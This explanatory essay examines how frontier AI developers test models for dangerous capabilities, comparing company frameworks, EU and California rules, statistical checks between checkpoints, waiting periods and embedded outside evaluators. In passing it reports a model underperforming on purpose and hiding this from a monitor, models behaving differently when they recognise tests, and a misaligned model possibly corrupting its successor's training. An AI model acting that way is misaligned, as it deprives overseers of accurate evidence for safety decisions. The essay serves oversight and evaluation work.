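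Stein-Perlman doesn't expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much. If he is right, a developer has little need to rig a test, because it can publish a strong score and still say that the model is below the threshold, as OpenAI did with o3. Proving intent would require more specific evidence, such as a message showing that a developer had a higher score for the same model and chose to rely on the lower one.

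## What do company frameworks and public rules require of the tests?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promise quite different things about testing, and a developer that relies on a weak test breaks a commitment only if it promised a strong one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has very few rules about how to test. It replaced an older policy in February, and Anthropic had amended it four times by July.

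| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version to test | The version it plans to deploy | Various checkpoints, with a full assessment before a new model's first external release | Not specified |
| Strength of elicitation | Best available scaffolds, highest settings, almost no refusals | "Appropriate" scaffolds and computing | Not specified |
| When to retest | After a significant change in capability or conditions of use | When a later version is materially more capable | No rule on rerunning tests, but a risk report every three to six months |
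| Margin for later gains | Treats results as a lower bound, with no set margin | Alerts set below the real threshold, with no set distance | Not specified |

### How hard must developers try, and on which version?

OpenAI says its tests should come close to "the full capability" that the attackers it has in mind could get from the model it plans to release. Testing an early checkpoint in a bare scaffold would clearly fall short of that. But it mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do before publishing a model's weights. This is much narrower than the commitment to test fine-tuned versions that Adler accused the company of dropping.

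OpenAI also regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving. It says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments but does not explain how. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, repeats the point about lower bounds but also says some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, which a lower bound alone cannot do.

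If a model underperforms on purpose, the Preparedness Framework suggests that OpenAI either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. The second option looks more realistic after the tests in which Astra hid its underperformance from a monitor.

Google DeepMind has more freedom to choose which version it tests. It counts two checkpoints as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, so the two o1 checkpoints in the 2024 dispute would probably have qualified. After further training, DeepMind uses general benchmarks and other evidence to look for a material increase in capability. It repeats the full assessment only if it finds such an increase and believes it could undermine the case for the model's safety. General benchmarks might not have detected o1's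 improvement in following instructions.

DeepMind says its evaluations need to be conservative because outsiders may put far more work into elicitation than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to put in significantly more effort than Google does. In that area, DeepMind may also use evidence of how much AI has sped up its own work.

Anthropic used to have the most detailed testing rules of the three. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied until February 2026, testers had to use models without safety training that might hide a capability. They also had to show that they couldn't get dangerous results with the resources a realistic attacker would have. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less, which would have addressed many of the problems with the early o1.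 If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

In its current policy, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk but doesn't say what that involves. The threshold for automated AI research is now met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Under that wording, an inconclusive test no longer counts as crossing the threshold.

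Anthropic says it made the change because AI is developing too quickly for anyone to specify the right evaluations in advance. It prefers to require strong arguments for safety, and it plans to have outside experts review its risk reports. The reviewers must know how dangerous-capability tests can mislead, and they can publish their disagreements. This could be a better protection than a fixed rule that nobody outside the company can check. However, the policy requires such a review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, asks for one. If a weak test fails to show that a model has crossed the threshold, the first condition could go unmet.

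Fewer of Anthropic's promises now depend on its thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. It now commits to delays only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads its competitors, although it says it may consider pausing in others.

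### Safety buffers and retesting

A developer can allow for later gains by setting a warning level well below the real threshold. Google DeepMind planned to do this in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing) and after every three months of fine-tuning. It would design the tests to give a warning before a model came within one such interval of a dangerous level.

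Suppose a model will become dangerous at 100 units of effective compute. Any test from about 17 units onward, a sixth of 100, must set off the alarm. In the worst case, DeepMind tests the model at 16 units and gets no warning. The next test comes at 96 units and sets off the alarm just before the model becomes dangerous.

The buffer is the same size as the gap between tests, so it leaves no room for error. If weak elicitation delays the alarm until 33 units, a test at 30 will give no warning, and the next test isn't due until 180 units, long after the model has become dangerous. Anthropic's original 2023 policy was more cautious. It had the same sixfold buffer but required a test after every fourfold increase. Under that policy, the alarm in this example could have come as late as 25 units and still given warning in time.

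Neither company has kept these numbers. Google DeepMind now sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its real ones and says it may test more often, or move the alerts, if progress is too fast for its buffer. If a model sets off an alert but DeepMind judges that it is still far from the real threshold, DeepMind may update the alert as part of its response. That's reasonable if the alert was badly placed, but DeepMind's judgement may rest on the same under-elicited tests.

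The 2026 version also added Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, explains that these are thresholds for significant but less than severe harm. They are separate from the alerts, which only warn that a model may be approaching a threshold for severe harm. The commentary welcomes the earlier thresholds but criticises DeepMind for saying little about when outside experts would be involved or what information they would receive.

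Anthropic kept the fourfold interval until February 2026 but changed its other numbers in October 2024. It extended the three-month testing interval to six months because it had found that frequent evaluations took time its teams could have spent improving their methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer and a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation. It replaced these with a general requirement to match the effort of likely attackers and to estimate informally how much later improvements would add. Anthropic still considered a precise buffer a worthwhile goal, but thought the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine its size.

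That is a fair objection to any particular number. But the six-month rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, so Anthropic had to consider fully retesting old models as elicitation methods improved. The current policy requires a risk report every three to six months covering all of Anthropic's publicly available models. Anthropic must include its test results, but the policy does not require it to rerun old tests with new methods.

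OpenAI has also moved away from fixed intervals. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for repeating evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI now reassesses its evaluations "as needed" when elicitation techniques change.

### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has more detailed testing rules than any of the three companies' current frameworks. The code helps developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, including prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and adjusting running time, scaffolds and tools. Its testers must at least match what the relevant attackers could do and how customers will probably use the model.

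When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, the code also requires it to leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and for any gains in capability after the assessment. The margin must be "appropriate", but the code sets no minimum size. A company that signs the code must still explain why the distance is large enough before it treats a score just below its threshold as sufficient.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions. They must get adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They must also get enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, compared with the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. A shorter period does not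 automatically break the code, because the figure is only an example.

The developer reports all this to the EU's AI Office. The report must describe how testers elicited the model's capabilities, compare scores across versions, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so it could look for broken tools and badly formatted answers itself. The public has no right to the full report, and developers publish summaries only where necessary.

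The code has stricter rules on updates than the company frameworks. A developer must complete a new full assessment before releasing any deliberate change to a model that materially undermines its safety case, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing per answer. A material improvement in testing methods is also a reason to update the report, even if the model stays the same. For each of its most capable models, the developer must provide an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similar to a safe model.

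After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against them if they follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This would remove several obstacles to proving false clearances.

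### Which rules are binding?

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. These include using state-of-the-art methods to evaluate any model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with such models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

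The Commission enforces the Act's rules for these models. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect for new models in August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model or order a recall. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

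California's SB 53 is binding too, but it requires much less of the tests. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

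SB 53 does not specify which checkpoint to test, how hard testers must try to draw out a model's capabilities, how long testing should take or how large a safety margin to leave. It also does not require an outside evaluator. A developer with a weak framework can comply with the law as long as it follows the framework and describes it truthfully. Only California's attorney general can seek fines for violations.

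It also matters which document counts as the framework. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, but the company's promise to use the best available scaffolds is in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that it includes practices that go beyond current law. If OpenAI tested a model with a poor scaffold, it might therefore break its own policy without violating SB 53. The Frontier Governance Framework does promise state-of-the-art evaluations, so the attorney general might still have a case, but "state-of-the-art" is harder to enforce than a specific standard. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, while Google DeepMind does not appear to.

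Two voluntary standards cover parts of the testing process that SB 53 leaves open. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including access, independence and transparency. STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a reporting standard, initially for chemical and biological benchmarks. A developer that follows it describes how it ran each test, how it elicited the model's capabilities and how the results affected its decision. However, a developer could follow STREAM in full and still run a weak test.

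### When may a developer skip the tests?

Repeating every test on a smaller or slightly modified model would waste time that testers could spend on a more dangerous one, so all of these frameworks allow some shortcuts. They differ in how much evidence the developer must give.

OpenAI's exemption for models that it fine-tunes or distils from a cleared one requires very little, because the framework doesn't say OpenAI must look for signs of a significant increase in capability. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Between its regular reports, it must analyse a newly released model only if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than those already covered.

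Google DeepMind can skip the full assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a few trusted testers. To do so, it must decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the dangerous level. This kind of exemption is sound because it doesn't depend on a capability estimate that might be wrong.

The EU code calls its version a "similarly safe or safer model". A developer that uses it doesn't need outside evaluators for the risk in question. To qualify, it compares the new model with a safe reference model and must show in its report to the AI Office that:

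- it doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
- it knows of no difference between the models, for instance in their design, tools or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

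The developer must also leave a wide enough margin for measurement error and missing information. OpenAI published considerably less than this when it skipped the self-improvement tests on its August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, although it may have given the AI Office more detail.

The reference model must normally have had a full assessment itself. This should stop a developer from clearing a series of models by comparing each with the one before, while small increases in capability add up. The exception is models released before the code was published in July 2025, which can serve as references without a full assessment under the code if the developer knows enough about them and has no other reason to think them unsafe. A developer could therefore still use an old false clearance to justify a new model, but only if the new model is no more capable than the old one.

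If a reference model loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or assess the newer model in full. That is a long time at the current pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in less than five months.

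## What would make a clearance trustworthy?

Rules can require a developer to test well, but the developer still has to show that it did. To trust a clearance, outsiders need to know that the testers got at least as much capability out of the model as a determined user could, and that the tested version was about as capable as the one in use. Most proposed remedies help more with one of these requirements than with the other.

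### Give testers an advantage over users

As Redwood Research argued, a developer can support an upper bound on misuse if its testers can do at least as much as likely attackers. Helpful-only versions of the model, fine-tuning, larger budgets and the developer's own scaffold can all help testers match or exceed attackers, and each narrows the elicitation gap.

The value of a larger token budget is the easiest to estimate. In UK AISI's hypothetical hacking example, a model's success rate rises by about 5.4 points each time the budget doubles. Suppose the attackers a developer worries about would spend 50 million tokens per attempt. If the trend continues, testers who allow 200 million will measure a score almost 11 points higher than those attackers could get with the same methods. That leaves some room for attackers with better methods. At AISI's average of $10 per run for 50 million tokens,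 ten attempts at each of 71 tasks with the larger budget would cost at most about $28,000. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but a small evaluator with many models to test may not be able to. In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that soaring computing costs were squeezing evaluators as models were becoming harder to measure.

Fine-tuning is harder for outsiders. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them as an attacker might, to see whether they could reach High capability in areas such as biology or hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. Their comments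 changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for any recommendations it rejected. This is a sensible compromise, although the reviewers had to rely on OpenAI's own runs.

Testers can also have more expertise than most users. When OpenAI assessed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave biology specialists a helpful-only model and let them try their own scenarios from start to finish. They then judged how much the model would help experts like themselves and how much it would help novices. Specialists may think of uses that a fixed set of questions leaves out.

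These advantages do not address the checkpoint gap, and they are hard to get when testing for AI self-improvement, because testers would need at least the same internal tools and computing power as the developer's own researchers. Better tools also may not help if a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that dealing with this requires giving evaluators deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

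### Show that the checkpoint can stand in for the release version

A developer that has tested a near-final checkpoint can run a sample of the same tasks on the release version and compare the results. It should decide in advance how large a difference it will accept, and repeat the full set of tests if the difference might be larger.

As an illustration, suppose the checkpoint scores 38% on a set of tasks with a threshold of 50%, which leaves a margin of 12 points. The developer sets aside 7 points for under-elicitation and allows at most 5 for the difference between the two versions. It then picks 100 tasks at random and runs both versions on each.

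The release version solves 9 tasks that the checkpoint fails, and fails 7 that the checkpoint solves. It is therefore 2 points better, well within the limit. But 100 tasks are too few to rule out a much larger difference. If the release version alone solves *b* tasks, the checkpoint alone solves *c*, and there are *n* comparisons, then approximately:

> difference = (b − c) / n
>
> standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n
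>
> upper limit = difference + 1.645 × standard error

The upper limit is the largest difference still plausible at the 95% confidence level. The table compares the first sample with one five times as large that has the same proportions.

| Comparisons | Only the release version succeeds | Only the checkpoint succeeds | Measured difference | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 7 | 2.0 points | 8.6 points | Retest in full |
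| 500 | 45 | 35 | 2.0 points | 4.9 points | Accept the checkpoint's results |

A developer that looked only at the measured difference would have accepted the checkpoint's results both times, which could easily lead to a false clearance. Suppose the release version is really 8 points better, and the two versions still get different results on about 16 tasks in 100. A sample of 100 tasks will then show a difference of 5 points or less about a quarter of the time. If weak elicitation had also lowered the checkpoint's score by the full 7 points, the release version could reach 53%, which is above the threshold.

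The developer could get 500 comparisons by running 100 tasks five times each, but the result would apply only to those tasks. The tasks should include long ones that use tools, because better instruction following is likely to make the most difference there. If the developer already has the checkpoint's results, it only needs to run the release version 500 times.

For many automated tests, a developer might as well rerun everything. Rerunning only a sample is more useful when the original test involved people, such as a laboratory study that nobody could repeat in the week before launch. The developer then has to assume that two versions of the model with similar automated scores would be about equally useful to a person in a laboratory.

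Setting the limit in advance matters because a company that is about to launch a model can call almost any difference incremental. METR (2024) described a similar problem with updating tests after a model reaches a worrying score, when developers may face intense pressure to build new tests that produce the result they want and have plenty of opportunity to do so.

The comparison can't detect under-elicitation that affects both versions equally. If both score close to zero because neither can use the scaffold's tools, the difference will be tiny and the clearance may still be false.

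### Test throughout training and again at the end

OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 during training and then ran its automated tests again on the release version. UK AISI has suggested a longer schedule, with tests at intervals across a model's whole life, whenever an event makes a meaningful increase in risk likely:

- The model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, either during training or after release.
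- The developer changes the system significantly, for instance by connecting it to new tools or letting users fine-tune it.
- Someone outside the company finds a way to get more out of the model, such as new agent software.

The benchmark trigger is the least reliable of these, because general tests can miss a narrow improvement.

Early rounds of testing can also make the final round faster, as they did when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But testers still need some time to read failed runs from the release version.

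If a developer tests several checkpoints, the safest choice is to judge the model by the highest score, though this tends to overstate its capability. If five checkpoints are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 4 points, the highest will be about 4.7 points too high on average. The error could lead to unnecessary safeguards but is unlikely to lead to a false clearance. Frequent testing also takes up staff time, which is why Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024.

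### Wait before using a new model

A minimum waiting period would stop a developer from shortening the tests to meet a launch date. In November 2026, Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposed applying one to use inside the company as well as to public release. A legislature would set the number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find. The procedure has four steps:

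1. The developer saves a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights.
2. For the next X days, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
3. Training continues in the meantime, and each later checkpoint has its own waiting period.
4. After X days of testing, the company may start using the checkpoint for other work.

With a 10-day wait, staff could start using a checkpoint filed on March 1 on March 11. If further training produced a better one on March 8, they could not use it until March 18. They would always be working with a model at least 10 days old, but training would never have to stop. Wang decided against blocking training because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Algorithms would also keep improving during the pause, so capabilities could jump once training resumed.

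The hash would also help with the checkpoint gap. If the developer changed the weights after filing, the hash would no longer match, so an auditor with access to the model could check whether the developer was using the version it had filed.

The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. This should stop a developer from avoiding the rule through a series of small improvements, because each checkpoint is compared with the last model that waited. But weak elicitation could make a checkpoint look less capable than it is, so the developer might wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't apply. Wang suggests a penalty for developers that make this mistake, though they may not discover it if they never test the model properly. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint, for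 instance to counter a model that is already causing harm.

Ten days is also short, because it includes only six to eight business days. According to the AEF-1 standard, as quoted by Chen, evaluators often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially new system. That would require a wait of about four weeks, or longer if evaluators didn't get access on the first day.

Anthropic has adopted a narrower version of Wang's proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model for this purpose, but Anthropic will wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Amodei's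 proposal covers only work on future frontier models, so it would allow other internal uses that Wang's would block.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait of this kind would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers could keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with high uncertainty. Both estimates come from forecasting models built by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent.

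The two posts are about whether a wait would slow AI down enough, so they treat the short delay as a weakness. For testing, it is more of an advantage. If the estimates are roughly right, a developer could give evaluators two months with each major model without falling years behind. But the extra time would not stop testers from using a poor scaffold or the company from explaining away a high score.

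### Place outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, soon after Apollo's three-day test of GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo gave three reasons why testing the final checkpoint is not enough:

- Some of the most serious risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, try to corrupt the training of its successor.
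- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model.
- Models increasingly recognise tests, so their behaviour during a test may be misleading.

Apollo was mainly concerned with loss of control, but the same access would help evaluators check a clearance. They could find out which checkpoint produced each score, read the failed runs, and see whether the company's researchers had a better scaffold than its testers. They could also ask whether anyone had recorded a higher score, instead of relying on a written assurance that nobody had.

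Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrate the difference. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only test scores would find that sort of doubt hard to support, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic made a mistake. The reviews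 covered different risks, so better access may not explain the whole difference between them.

OpenAI began a more limited arrangement with Apollo Research on November 16. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the company's control over those models or their successors. Because the pilot focuses on alignment, it won't directly test whether OpenAI has wrongly cleared a model of a dangerous capability.

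In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the project and OpenAI's choice of evaluators, which also include METR and the research companies Goodfire and Transluce. He complained that the project falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

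Some critics doubt that embedded evaluators can be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has itself disclosed the social ties. Apollo Research accepts part of this criticism in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warning that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

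### Early tests or final tests?

Testers who start early see a weaker model, but those who wait for the final version may see it only after the company has used earlier versions for months. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that, when it was written, Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos from the public for four months and still had not released it. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton used METR's data to compare the models that most Anthropic employees could use with those available to the public. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026.

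Testing at both points still leaves a gap between them. Suppose a model gains 2 points a week on a test with a threshold of 50. The developer tests a checkpoint in week 0, when it scores 40, and staff start using the model in week 2, always in its newest version. The developer tests it again in week 10, when it scores 60. Both results are correct for the versions tested. But the model reached 50 in week 5, so staff used it for five weeks without knowing that it had crossed the threshold.

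A developer that tested every four weeks would find out in week 8, three weeks after the crossing. If staff also had to wait until each new checkpoint had been tested before using it, the developer would find out before any internal use, provided the tests were accurate. Regular testing and a waiting period work better together than either does alone.

Even then, the company would have to store the dangerous model safely. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that someone could steal the weights of a model that nobody is using. A company may also never plan to release a model, as with the prototype in the Hugging Face incident, in which case a test just before release would never happen.

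Some writers would deal with the timing problem by shortening the gap between internal use and public release. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would require 90 days of public use before a company could use a model to build its successor. Users might then discover capabilities that testers had missed.

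But the public would include people who want to misuse the model, and the first sign of a false clearance could be an attack. So a rule like Patel's would be safest for models that developers can already clear of misuse by a wide margin. The rule could also pressure developers to release a model early, because they couldn't use it for research on its successor until the 90 days were over.

### METR's case for a wider assessment

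METR has spent years testing models' capabilities before release and still thinks such tests can prevent many harms, but it argued in January 2025 that they are not enough. It wanted companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training, test for dangerous ones earlier, protect the model throughout development, and tell the public more about the risks. In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR announced that it would periodically assess the risk from each company as a whole instead of one model at a time.

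METR now recommends an assessment with three parts. The first examines incidents inside the company and whether training might be hiding signs of worse misalignment. The second examines whether AI agents working there could cause serious harm without anyone catching them. The third measures how much AI is speeding up the company's progress.

Measuring progress is the most useful way to check a clearance in AI self-improvement, because it directly captures the effect on research that the threshold describes. The Straits Times reported that, according to METR, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An estimate like this already reflects the tools and scaffolds the company's researchers use, so testers don't have to reproduce them. But it arrives late, because researchers must use a model for some time before anyone can measure its effect on their work.

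A wider assessment depends more on information the developer controls, which is the main objection to it. An evaluator can run a capability test and see the result, but judging how a company uses AI internally requires incident logs, training records and access to staff. The company decides which records to keep and may be able to stop the evaluator from publishing them. Other researchers can't repeat an assessment based on private records, though they can repeat at least some capability tests once a model is public.

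Evaluators disagree about how much of this evidence the public needs to see. Apollo Research has argued that an independent reviewer could examine sensitive details of a training run and publish only the conclusion. This would protect trade secrets and might persuade companies to share more. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so it is too early to talk of auditing a company's claims. An accountant can publish a short opinion because other accountants broadly agree on how to reach one. Without similar agreement on AI risk, outsiders need to see the evidence to judge whether the reviewer interpreted it well.

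Cotra's argument is stronger for loss of control than for capability tests, because capability evaluators at least agree on what counts as solving a task. But they have no agreed way to decide when they have tried hard enough to get a model to solve it, so if a developer says only that its model is below a threshold, readers have to take a lot on trust. A developer could publish the checkpoints tested, the budgets, the scores from each method and the margin it left below the threshold without explaining how to carry out an attack.

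METR's terms for the November review were a partial solution. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing information. Amodei now proposes a law requiring every frontier company to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland supports the idea. A legal requirement would address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Evaluators would still need enough staff to use the access and would still depend on the company to record what its models had done.
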